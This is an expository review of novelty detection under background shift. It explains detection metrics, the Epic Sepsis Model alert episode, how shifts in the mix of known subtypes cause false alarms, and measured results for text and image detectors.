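# Novelty detection when the make-up of known classes shifts: how false alarms arise and what has been tried against them

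## What a novelty detector does and how it is scored

Novelty detection is the task of finding inputs that belong to none of the categories in a machine-learning model's training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this by itself. If its training photographs show only shops and offices, it will label a photograph of a mountain as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. A novelty detector works alongside the classifier and flags the mountain photograph so that a person can look at it, or engineers can gather more like it and add a category.

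The task has several names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), uses "novelty detection" when the only job is to separate new inputs from familiar ones, and "open-set recognition" when the model must also sort the familiar inputs into their correct classes. It treats "out-of-distribution detection" as mostly interchangeable with open-set recognition.

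### Known classes, novel classes and two collections of data

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) illustrates the problem with photographs of places. The model learns from the source data, which are labelled pictures of indoor scenes in two known classes, shopping places and workplaces. After deployment it receives the target data, which are unlabelled pictures of more shopping places and workplaces, along with some mountains, the novel class. Each known class has subtypes, such as bakeries among the shopping places, and their proportions may differ between the source and target data.

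The target data are therefore a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × known classes + α × novel class

Here α is the fraction of the target data that is novel. If mountains are the novel class and 20 of 1,000 target photographs show them, α is 0.02. α is not known in advance because the target data are unlabelled. The known part of the mixture may also differ from the source data, which causes most of the difficulty.

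### The novelty score and the threshold

The detector computes a single number, the novelty score, for each input. The score should be high for mountains and low for indoor scenes. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it.

A simple novelty score is one minus the probability the classifier gives to its most likely class. Suppose the classifier gives an office photograph a 97% probability of being a workplace, and a mountain photograph 55% for workplace and 45% for shopping. The scores are 0.03 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.3 flags only the mountain as novel. This method fails whenever the classifier gives a high probability to a known class for an input that belongs to none of them.

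Another design adds a "novel" output to the model's outputs for the known classes. The score is the novel output minus the largest known output, with a natural threshold at zero. Training the novel output requires data that might contain novel inputs, and the source data contain none.

### Source-only and adaptive detectors

A source-only detector is built from source data alone. Older examples include the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, and kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the training data fill each region and flags inputs from sparse regions. Source-only detectors are convenient because they can score a single input as soon as it arrives. If a self-driving car may need to hand control to its driver immediately, it can use only this kind of detector, at least for the first unfamiliar object it encounters.

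People who build a novelty detector have to guess how novel inputs will differ from known ones. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) cites theoretical work showing that guarantees for this setting are often impossible without restrictive assumptions about the model and the target data.

An adaptive detector trains on labelled source data and a batch of unlabelled target data. The simplest version is a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Its output is the novelty score. Mountains occur only in the target data, so a good discriminator should score them high. This approach suits cases where inputs accumulate before anyone acts on them, as with a month of pathology slides. Once trained, the detector can also score single inputs, but it is fitted to the novelty in its training batch, so a different novel class later would probably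 require a new batch.

Access to target data also makes some guarantees possible. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) studies the case of a clean training set of known classes plus an unlabelled set in which a fraction α of the inputs are novel. Given an upper bound on α, the paper's algorithm has a guarantee on the share of novel inputs it detects, and it is designed to keep false alarms few.

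A task's name does not reliably indicate which data a detector uses. Yang and colleagues define open-set recognition by its goal, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as a setting where the learner has unlabelled target data.

### Errors at one threshold

Three quantities describe a detector once its threshold is fixed:

- The false alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the detector flags.
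- Recall is the share of novel inputs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are novel.

The 1,000 target photographs in the earlier example are 980 indoor scenes and 20 mountains. If the detector scores 49 of the indoor photographs above every mountain and the other 931 below every mountain, a threshold just below the lowest-scoring mountain catches all 20 mountains, so recall is 100%. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is only 20 out of 69, or 29%, so more than two thirds of the flags are wrong even though most people would call the detector good.

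The novel share does the damage. Write r for recall and f for the false alarm rate, and precision is

αr / (αr + (1 − α)f)

When α is small, even a low f can produce many false alarms because there are so many known inputs. To reach 90% precision here while still catching every mountain, the detector would have to keep its false alarm rate to about 0.2%, or two indoor photographs.

Nobody can compute these numbers on unlabelled target data, so teams use what they can measure. Chaudhari and colleagues define their false positive rate on the source data, where every flag is an error by construction. They also use "recall" for the share of all target data that the detector flags. In the example, this "recall" is 6.9%, although the detector caught every mountain. The false alarm rate on source data matches the rate on target data only if the known classes have stayed the same. A threshold that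 flags 1% of old indoor photographs may flag a much larger share of the new ones.

### AUROC, AUPRC and the rare novel class

Researchers who compare detectors usually want a score that does not depend on a single threshold. One such score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

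AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guesses at random scores about α, so the baseline changes with α and is about 0.02 in the mountain example.

The table compares that example with a balanced collection. In both, 5% of the indoor photographs rank above every mountain photograph, and the other 95% rank below all of them.

| | 20 mountains, 980 indoor | 500 mountains, 500 indoor |
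|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate with all mountains caught | 5% | 5% |
| Precision with all mountains caught | 29% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The detector ranks equally well in both columns, so AUROC does not change. AUPRC falls by four fifths because mountains became rare. Real detectors also show a gap between AUROC and AUPRC. On scene photographs with an average novel share of 7%, Chaudhari and colleagues' domain discriminator averaged an AUROC of 0.91 and an AUPRC of 0.54.

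In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute a conclusion many people draw from examples like this, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. They found 424 publications making the claim, 167 of them without a citation for it. Their argument starts from two formulas. AUROC is one minus the average false alarm rate over thresholds set at the scores of the novel inputs. AUPRC uses the same false alarm rates but divides each by the share of all inputs that score above the threshold before averaging, then multiplies the average by the share of known inputs and subtracts the result from one.

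The division means that errors near the top of the ranking, where few inputs score higher, count for more. McDermott and colleagues make this precise by considering a known input ranked just above a novel one. Swapping the two inputs raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the higher up they are. They therefore argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on class imbalance alone. They recommend AUPRC when only the top of the list goes on to an expensive check, and AUROC when misses do the most harm or when the relative harms are not yet known.

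They also object that AUPRC can be unfair, because under certain conditions it gives more weight to improvements in whichever subgroup has more positives. A team that tuned a novelty detector by AUPRC on pooled data from two hospitals could end up improving detection at the hospital with more novel cases at the other's expense.

Chaudhari and colleagues cite this work but still prefer AUPRC because it emphasises giving novel inputs the highest scores, which they say matters most when the novel class is very rare. Wanting novel inputs to score highest is a sound reason and agrees with the advice of McDermott and colleagues. Rarity is a weaker reason, because McDermott and colleagues' theorems rule it out as grounds for preferring AUPRC. AUROC would be the more natural main metric for a detector that must not miss a new tumour type. Chaudhari and colleagues sensibly report both, but AUPRC values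 are not comparable between experiments with different shares of novel inputs. The table shows how much AUPRC can change while the detector's ranking ability stays the same.

### OSCR

AUROC and AUPRC don't measure whether the model puts known inputs in the right class. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to measure both this and novelty detection. An input is accepted when the classifier gives some known class a probability above the threshold. OSCR plots the share of known inputs that the model accepts and classifies correctly against the share of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts as known.

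Dhamija and colleagues call that second quantity the false positive rate, but it measures the opposite error from a false alarm. Under OSCR, a false positive is a mountain classified as "workplace", not an office flagged as novel. The same confusion can arise with other evaluations that Yang and colleagues describe, which treat known inputs as the positive class.

Papers often reduce the curve to its area, which is also called OSCR. This area can never exceed the model's plain accuracy on known classes, because rejecting inputs can only remove correct answers. A middling OSCR can therefore come from an excellent detector paired with a weak classifier. For instance, Chaudhari and colleagues' own method averaged 0.98 in AUROC on the scene photographs but 0.81 in OSCR, with an accuracy of 0.83 on the known classes. The area is not always available. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification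 Techniques* (2024) describes methods that give so many inputs a probability of practically 1 that no threshold yields a low error rate on novel inputs, so the curve stops before reaching low error rates.

### Why false alarms matter

Each false alarm takes up someone's attention, and people who get too many of them stop responding. A well-documented example from a related area is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, and alerts hospital staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them.

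*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

Accounts of this episode usually make the number of wrong alerts sound more certain than it is. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerting spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that withdrew the tool. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, leaving sicker patients on the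 wards, which could explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

The tool estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis and did not assess whether the patient belonged to a new group. The episode illustrates a shift in the patient population, but it is not evidence about how novelty detectors perform.

Because sepsis is rare, most of the tool's alarms can be false even when it separates cases from non-cases well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested its second version at four health systems. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% of the hospital visits analysed involved sepsis, it reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only one flagged visit in five was a true case. Muting repeated alerts is a common remedy, but it can also suppress correct alerts. When *Patient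 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this muting, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, little better than chance. The paper suggests that early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones.

Wald and Saria use the Michigan case to motivate their work on novelty detection because two things changed there at once. Patients with a new disease arrived, and the mix of ordinary patients changed. Early in the pandemic only people with urgent needs came in, and those with planned operations returned later. The hospital could not filter out the COVID-19 patients, since nobody had a diagnosis on arrival. A novelty detector would have had to flag the patients with the new disease without also flagging the altered mix of familiar patients.

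## What background shift is, and what it is not

The change in the mix of ordinary patients at the Michigan hospital is an example of background shift, which concerns only the known part of the target mixture. Background shift means that P(known), the distribution of known-class inputs that arrive after deployment, differs from P(source), the distribution of the source data.

The definition does not involve α, the novel share. Indoor photographs can shift whether or not mountains have arrived. If mountains arrive and the indoor photographs do not shift, P(known) equals P(source). Most work on learning from one labelled group plus an unlabelled mixture assumes this equality, called "selected completely at random". Wald and Saria object that the assumption is very restrictive, because populations tend to change over time.

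### A change in the mix of subtypes

P(known) can differ from P(source) in many ways. Wald and Saria concentrate on one, in which both distributions mix the same hidden groups in different proportions:

P(source) = γ₁G₁ + γ₂G₂ + … + γ_K G_K

P(known) = γ̂₁G₁ + γ̂₂G₂ + … + γ̂_K G_K

Each G is the distribution of inputs within one subtype, such as bakery photographs. The γ's are the subtypes' shares in the source data, and the γ̂'s are their shares among the known inputs in the target data. Each set of shares adds up to one. Only the shares change, so bakery photographs taken after deployment look like those taken before.

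Suppose the source photographs are 45% bookshops, 5% bakeries, 25% offices and 25% laboratories. After deployment, the known photographs are 10% bookshops and 40% bakeries, with offices and laboratories unchanged. If 20 of 1,000 target photographs show mountains, the other 980 include 392 bakeries, compared with 49 under the old mix. Bookshops and bakeries both belong to the class of shopping places, which still makes up half of the known photographs, so even an engineer who had the class labels would find no change by counting them.

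Chaudhari and colleagues build some of their test data this way. The class "aquatic mammals" in CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. Chaudhari and colleagues vary the proportions of these animals between source and target and keep the shares of the main classes fixed.

### How it relates to other shifts

Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for adapting models to new data, gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. Under label shift, which the paper calls target shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Under conditional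 shift, P(x|y) or P(y|x) changes.

The table applies these terms to the photographs of places.

| What happens after deployment | Usual name | What stays the same | Background shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces rise from 50% to 80% of indoor photographs | Label shift | The mix of photographs inside each class | Yes |
| Bakeries rise from 10% to 80% of shopping places | Subtype shift | The two classes' shares, and the look of each subtype | Yes |
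| Photographers take more pictures at night | Covariate shift | The correct label for any given photograph | Yes |
| A new camera tints every picture of a shop | Conditional shift | The two classes' shares | Yes |
| Mountains appear | Arrival of a novel class | All the indoor photographs | No |

Background shift is the general term for the first four rows. The rows also overlap, which often causes confusion. The extra bakeries change P(x|y) for shopping places, so they fit the definition of conditional shift. They usually fit covariate shift as well, because a clear picture of a bakery shows a shopping place however many bakeries there are. Chaudhari and colleagues write "background/covariate shift" when describing their product review experiment. The bakeries do not fit label shift, because the class shares stayed the same while the contents of one class changed.

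The match with covariate shift fails for ambiguous inputs. For example, a close-up of a steel counter might be equally common among bakery photographs and laboratory photographs, and never occur elsewhere. The source data has 5 bakery photographs for every 25 laboratory photographs, so the close-up shows a shopping place with probability 5/30, or 17%. Among the known target photographs the ratio is 40 to 25, so the probability rises to 62% and the best guess at the label changes, even though the picture is the same.

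Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study this situation for ordinary classification, without a novel class. They call it latent subgroup shift and show that corrections designed for covariate shift or label shift leave an error. With the steel counter, a method that assumes covariate shift keeps the old 17%. So does a method that assumes label shift, because it detects no change in the class shares.

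Class shares and class contents can also change together. *RLSbench* (2023), another benchmark of adaptation methods, calls this "relaxed label shift". This combined shift probably describes most deployments better than any single row of the table.

### Labelled subtypes would make it label shift

Suppose annotators had labelled the source photographs as bookshops, bakeries, offices and laboratories instead of just shopping places and workplaces. The share of the class "bakery" would then rise from 5% to 40%, while bakery photographs would look the same as before. This is label shift by definition, even though only the labels on the photographs have changed.

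Adding the mountains gives the problem that Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) define in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. The shares of the known classes can change arbitrarily and one new class may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class must stay the same.

The extra labels make the correction simple in principle. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that when the source data include subtype labels, label-shift techniques work with the subtype in place of the class. For the steel counter, the old probabilities are 1/6 for a bakery and 5/6 for a laboratory. Multiplying each by the ratio of the subtype's new share to its old one, which is 8 for bakeries and 1 for laboratories, gives 8/6 and 5/6. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 62% for the bakery, which is the correct answer.

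Estimating the ratios does not require target labels either. Suppose a classifier trained on the source data assigns the label "bakery" to 90% of bakeries and 10% of everything else. If it assigns that label to 42% of a batch of photographs from known classes, the bakery share b must satisfy 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.42, so b is 40%. A novel class in the batch, such as mountains, complicates this calculation because the classifier may label some of its photographs "bakery".

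Tabula Muris, a dataset that records gene activity in single cells of many types, has served as an example of both label shift and background shift. Garg and colleagues gave their learner the cell types in the source data, so a change in the proportions of cell types was label shift. Wald and Saria reused the set-up but withheld the cell types, which made the same kind of change background shift with hidden subtypes.

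Wald and Saria argue that relying on subtype labels would require a hospital to define every patient subgroup that might shift, record which patients belong to each, and then estimate the changes accurately. This objection seems right for a hospital in a pandemic, where nobody knew beforehand which subgroups would matter, but less convincing where the relevant groups are obvious and already recorded. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that organisations may collect sensitive demographic labels for training but lack them at deployment. Their correction needs these labels only in the source data. They also propose a method for unlabelled subgroups that uses indirect evidence in the source data, such as a patient's region as a stand-in for income. That method needs further variables and assumptions, and like their correction, it was built for problems without a novel class.

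### Two other meanings of "background"

In background shift, "background" means the known classes, not the scenery behind the subject of a photograph. The known classes shift if shops begin to appear in front of snow instead of pavements, but also if bakeries replace bookshops in front of the same pavement. In the running example, scenery is the novel class.

The second meaning comes from research on text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which are independent of it. When the task is to sort positive reviews from negative ones, words of praise are semantic features and words like "movie" and "book" are background features. A model trained on IMDB film reviews and then given GoodReads book reviews faces what they call background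 shift.

Arora and colleagues count the book reviews as inputs to detect. In novelty detection under background shift, flagging a shifted but familiar input is a mistake, so the same behaviour can make a method look good in one literature and bad in the other. Arora and colleagues do concede that adapting the model may be better than flagging inputs when the shift is mostly in the background, since their classifiers often coped well with the new text.

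The two definitions also cover different changes. Arora and colleagues require background features to be equally common under every label. Features that identify a bakery occur only among shopping places, so an increase in bakeries would not be a background shift under their definition.

Yang and colleagues distinguish "sensory" anomaly detection, which flags any change in how inputs look, from "semantic" anomaly detection, which flags only new categories. Both are legitimate goals. An inspector looking for forged artworks, for example, wants sensory detection, because a forgery belongs to the same category as the original.

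### Where a known class ends

The definition is clear as long as everyone agrees on what counts as a known class. Several cases put pressure on that.

A subtype that never occurred in training, such as florists, may appear in the target data. Florists are shopping places, so their arrival changes the known part of the target data and is a background shift under the general definition. The subtype formulas also allow it, with a source share of zero. But support overlap, the condition that every kind of known input in the target also occurred in the source, rules it out. The paper by Chaudhari and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, has versions that treat this condition differently. One makes support overlap part of the definition of background shift, so the arrival of florists is not a background shift. Another states it as a separate assumption,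 so the arrival is a background shift for which the method's guarantees don't hold.

The second wording is more useful because it defines the shift by the change in the world, not by the conditions under which somebody can deal with it, and people who run a detector have to deal with florists under either definition. The data give the detector little basis for treating florists as familiar and mountains as novel, because both are present in the target and absent from the source. Florists are familiar only because a person has decided that they count as shopping places.

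A subtype that occurred once in every 10,000 source inputs satisfies support overlap, but it may be missing from the data. A random sample of 10,000 source photographs has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance. If the sample contained none, the engineer would face the florist problem and have no way of knowing that support overlap holds.

Wald and Saria address rare subtypes with their Scarcity-of-Unicorns assumption. Roughly, any group of inputs that was rare in the source must not become much more common among the known inputs in the target. In their experiments, "rare" means at most 1% of the source data. A subtype that rises from 0.01% to 10% would badly strain this assumption without violating support overlap. For practical purposes, their criterion is more useful than support overlap, because a detector trained on one example of a subtype is hardly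 better at recognizing it than a detector trained on none.

Whether a change counts as novelty or background shift depends on the task. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, Chaudhari and colleagues use product categories such as software, digital music and musical instruments as the classes. Reviews of musical instruments are novel if the training data contain none. A rise in angry software reviews is only a background shift, because software is a known category and the training data already contain some angry reviews.

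If the label is sentiment instead, a guitar review is just another positive or negative review from an unfamiliar domain, and a detector should accept it. Chaudhari and colleagues discarded reviews with three stars out of five to keep positive and negative apart. If such reviews turned up later, they would be a novel class for a model that sorts by sentiment, provided its designers treated "neutral" as a separate category, but an unseen subtype for a model that sorts by product.

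The same input can therefore be novel or familiar, depending on the chosen labels. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hotdog detector, which should ideally treat French and American hotdogs as one concept. Even if every training picture showed an American hotdog, a French one would count as familiar for this detector, but it would be novel if the known class were "American hotdog".

Wald and Saria, by contrast, count an unseen subtype as a novelty to be detected. They use "novel category" and "novel subgroup" interchangeably, and in their experiments on cells they pick one cell type as the novelty and vary the proportions of the others. That makes sense in a hospital, where a new kind of patient deserves attention even if the records system would file them under an existing heading. It would make less sense for a shop owner sorting photographs. The definition of background shift does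 not determine whether an unseen subtype should raise a flag, so whoever commissions a detector has to decide that in advance.

An input can belong to both a novel and a known category. Wald and Saria also test their method on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records in which the categories are conditions such as kidney disease, liver disease and pneumonia. One patient can have several of these at once. If pneumonia is the novel category, a patient with both pneumonia and kidney disease belongs to both the novel and the known part of the two-part mixture, but the mixture allows only one.

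## How the shift turns familiar inputs into false alarms

Background shift causes false alarms in source-only and adaptive detectors for different reasons. A source-only detector scores each kind of input as it did before, but the kinds it always scored high become more common. An adaptive detector trains on the target data, so it can flag whatever has become more common there, whether or not it is new.

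### When a rare subtype becomes common

Suppose the source photographs all belong to one known class, shopping places, and 95% of them show bookshops and 5% bakeries. At the operator's threshold, a source-only detector flags 2% of the bookshops and 62% of the bakeries. Its false alarm rate on the source data is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%

After deployment, bakeries make up 70% of the known photographs. The detector is the same and the new bakery photographs look like the old ones, so it still flags 62% of them. The false alarm rate is now

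0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 62% = 44%

Suppose also that 5% of the target photographs show mountains and the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 photographs it correctly flags 450 mountains. Under the old mix it would also have flagged 475 shops, for a precision of 49%. Under the new mix it flags 4,180 shops, and precision falls to 10%.

With two subtypes, the change in the false alarm rate is the change in one subtype's share multiplied by the difference between the two flag rates. Here that is 65 points times 0.60, or 39 points. If the detector flagged bookshops and bakeries equally often, no change in the mix could affect the false alarm rate. If bakeries disappeared, the rate would fall to 2%. The size of a shift is therefore a poor predictor of its harm. Even a rise in bakeries from 5% to 10% would cut precision from 49% to 37%.

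AUROC changes in the same way. For a mixed set of known inputs, it is the average of the subtypes' separate AUROCs, weighted by their shares. If a random mountain scores higher than a random bookshop 99% of the time and a random bakery 80% of the time, AUROC is 0.98 under the old mix and 0.86 under the new one. A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more mountains, because many bakeries score as high as mountains.

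### Why some familiar inputs score high

The example assumes that the detector flags bakeries more often. A detector that estimates density would do so partly because bakeries are rare. The density of the source data is the sum of the subtypes' densities, each multiplied by its share. If bookshops and bakeries are equally varied, the source data are 19 times sparser around bakeries than around bookshops. If the density were also even within each subtype, a threshold that flags the sparsest 5% of the source data would flag every bakery and no bookshop. Real subtypes have dense and sparse parts, so the threshold can flag some bookshops and miss some bakeries.

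*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) includes an odd-looking image of the digit 5 that the classifier labelled 0. The detector flagged the image because it lay in a sparse region of the data. The paper calls the flag correct, which is reasonable if the goal is to catch the classifier's mistakes. In novelty detection, however, it is a false alarm because 5 is a known class.

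Rarity can also raise scores that depend on the classifier's confidence. Wald and Saria cite earlier findings that large models often perform poorly on small subgroups. A classifier trained on only a few bakeries may well be less sure about the next one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more generally that common source-only scores measure something other than the probability that an input belongs to a new class. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, while confidence-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Both kinds of score can therefore be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones.

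Li and colleagues' clearest evidence about familiar inputs comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, and human annotators have recorded which ones. High uncertainty is reasonable for a picture that shows both a desk and a keyboard. Li and colleagues found that the models' average uncertainty was much higher on these multi-label pictures than on other ImageNet pictures. Confidence-based scores separated the multi-label pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

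Multi-label pictures are in effect a subtype with a high flag rate. They score high because they are ambiguous, not because they are rare. If users began to submit more cluttered photographs, false alarms would rise just as they did with the bakeries. More training data might not help, since a picture with two correct labels remains ambiguous however many examples the classifier has.

Feature-based scores have a related weakness. The Mahalanobis distance, a common one, measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the training features vary in each direction. When Li and colleagues restricted this score to the feature directions that helped separate ImageNet from one particular set of novel pictures, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The useful directions differed from one set to another, so nobody could have chosen them before the novel class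 appeared. A source-only detector has to use all the directions, including many along which familiar inputs may vary for reasons unrelated to novelty.

A better density estimate does not reliably fix the problem either. How likely an input is to be novel depends on its density among novel inputs divided by its density among known ones, and a density estimate supplies only the denominator. A bakery photograph may be rare in the source data but far rarer among novel photographs of mountains. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to image features from ImageNet, then replaced its estimated covariances with a trivial default in steps. The model detected novel pictures better as its fit to the known data got worse.

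Li and colleagues conclude that detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on known classes is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong in practice, and they acknowledge that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A score that measures rarity or ambiguity can stand in for novelty while rare and ambiguous inputs make up a small part of the known data. Background shift can increase their share with no sign of the change in the source data.

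A high score also doesn't reliably show why an input scored high. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) applied several detectors to models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They gave the detectors altered CIFAR-10 images, such as flipped pictures, and images from other collections, such as butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated each group well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily with one another. Flipped images tended to score closer to ordinary ones than butterflies did, so the score carried some information about the kind of change.

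Jaziri and colleagues also prove a limit on any single score. Unless almost every value of the score corresponds to exactly one input, at least two other distinct distributions of inputs produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the known data. A test that uses only the score cannot tell the three apart. The proof does not show that mountains and bakeries are among these distributions, so a particular score may still separate a particular novel class from a particular shift.

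### Measurements on shifted text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* provides some of the clearest numbers on how strongly density and confidence scores react to familiar tasks in unfamiliar language. Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. For the density score, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the training text and measured perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the next words poorly. For the confidence score, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model of similar size, as a classifier and used the probability of its most likely label.

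In 12 of the pairs, the task stayed nearly the same while the kind of text changed. In the other two, the new text belonged to classes that were absent from training. Another 20 pairs come from different genres within a single dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows a selection.

| Training text | New text | AUROC, density | AUROC, confidence | Accuracy, old text → new text |
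|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.99 | 0.58 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 95.5% → 95.4% |
| Sentence pairs from fiction | Sentence pairs from telephone calls | 0.92 | 0.51 | 86.1% → 84.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 90.1% → 67.5% |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.60 | 0.79 | Not applicable |
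| Four types of encyclopedia entry | Ten other types | 0.75 | 0.89 | Not applicable |

In the first four rows, the new texts belong to known classes, so a high AUROC is a failure for a novelty detector. It is a success only in the last two rows, where the classes are new. The density score separated film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly but did little better than chance at finding new news topics. The confidence score was better at finding new classes and reacted less to a change in the kind of text. The density score reacted more strongly than the confidence score in 11 of the 12 pairs where only the kind of text changed.

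Arora and colleagues also report the share of old text flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the new text. For GPT-2, with SST-2 film reviews as the old text and Yelp business reviews as the new, that share is 5.2%. A team that chose this threshold after testing on film reviews would expect false alarms on about one review in 20. If business reviews then arrived, the detector would flag 95% of them, although RoBERTa classified their sentiment slightly more accurately than that of the film reviews. With the confidence score, a threshold that flags 95% of the business reviews also flags 83% of the film reviews, so a switch from film to business reviews would raise the false-alarm rate much less.

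Suppose a classifier is trained on film reviews, and a new review contains the word "restaurant", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews. The word lowers the probability of the text as a whole but does not make either label more likely, so an ideal classifier's confidence would not change. Subtypes are only partly protected in this way, because the features that identify a bakery do affect the probabilities of the labels.

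A larger classifier could also lose some of the protection and raise more false alarms. When Arora and colleagues repeated the IMDB-to-Yelp test with bigger models, the confidence score separated the two kinds of review much better. They speculate that the larger model had learned some of the background features.

Research on images is also divided over such inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) counts shifted inputs from known classes as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them, whereas *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says detectors should flag them because the network may be unreliable on them. The accuracy figures for text support each view in some cases. Flagging business reviews would waste a reader's time, since the classifier handled them well. Flagging the RTE sentence pairs could be useful, because accuracy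 there fell by more than 22 points. A team looking for new classes might still prefer to monitor accuracy separately.

These datasets are an extreme case of background shift. The source data contained no business reviews, so their share rose from zero and support overlap did not hold. If 5% of the training reviews had been about businesses, GPT-2 would probably have assigned the later ones higher probability. The results show that density-based novelty scores can be high for familiar classes, but they do not measure how much a moderate change in proportions would degrade detection.

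### Measurements on shifted images

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, tested four established detectors that train only on normal images and should flag anything abnormal. They ran them on four image collections, first with normal and abnormal test images like those in training, then with shifted versions of both. In one test, a single digit was the normal class and the other nine were anomalies. The detectors trained on MNIST's plain grey handwritten digits and were then tested on MNIST-M, in which random coloured patches cover the same kinds of digits.

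One of the strongest detectors was RD4AD. It contains a fixed network that extracts features from an image and a second network that learns to reproduce those features for normal images. A large mismatch between the two is a sign of an anomaly. Cao and colleagues report these AUROC values for it:

| Collection | Original test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.99 on plain digits | 0.58 with coloured patches |
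| PACS, seven types of object | 0.81 on photographs | 0.61 on art, 0.60 on cartoons, 0.55 on sketches |
| CIFAR-10, small images | 0.85 | 0.76 with changed brightness, 0.59 with noise |
| MVTec, industrial parts | 0.99 | 0.97 with changed brightness, 0.90 with noise |

A plot of the scores for PACS, with houses as the normal class, shows that houses in an unfamiliar style received high anomaly scores that overlapped with those of real anomalies. Cao and colleagues explain that a detector can mistake the background or style of its training images for part of what makes an object normal. Some shifted anomalies also received low scores because they resembled the training images in style. Both false alarms and misses therefore contributed to the fall in AUROC, and the table does not show how much each contributed.

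Cao and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a method they call GNL. It trains the detector to produce similar features for an image and for altered copies of it, and adjusts the features of each test image towards the statistics of a training image. AUROC on the coloured digits rose from 0.58 to 0.71, still far below the 0.97 that GNL reached on plain ones. On the industrial parts, even the unmodified detector lost little when the brightness changed. The loss depends heavily on how severe the shift is. At the strongest changes in contrast, the standard detectors lost roughly 30 to 35 points, while GNL lost about 5.

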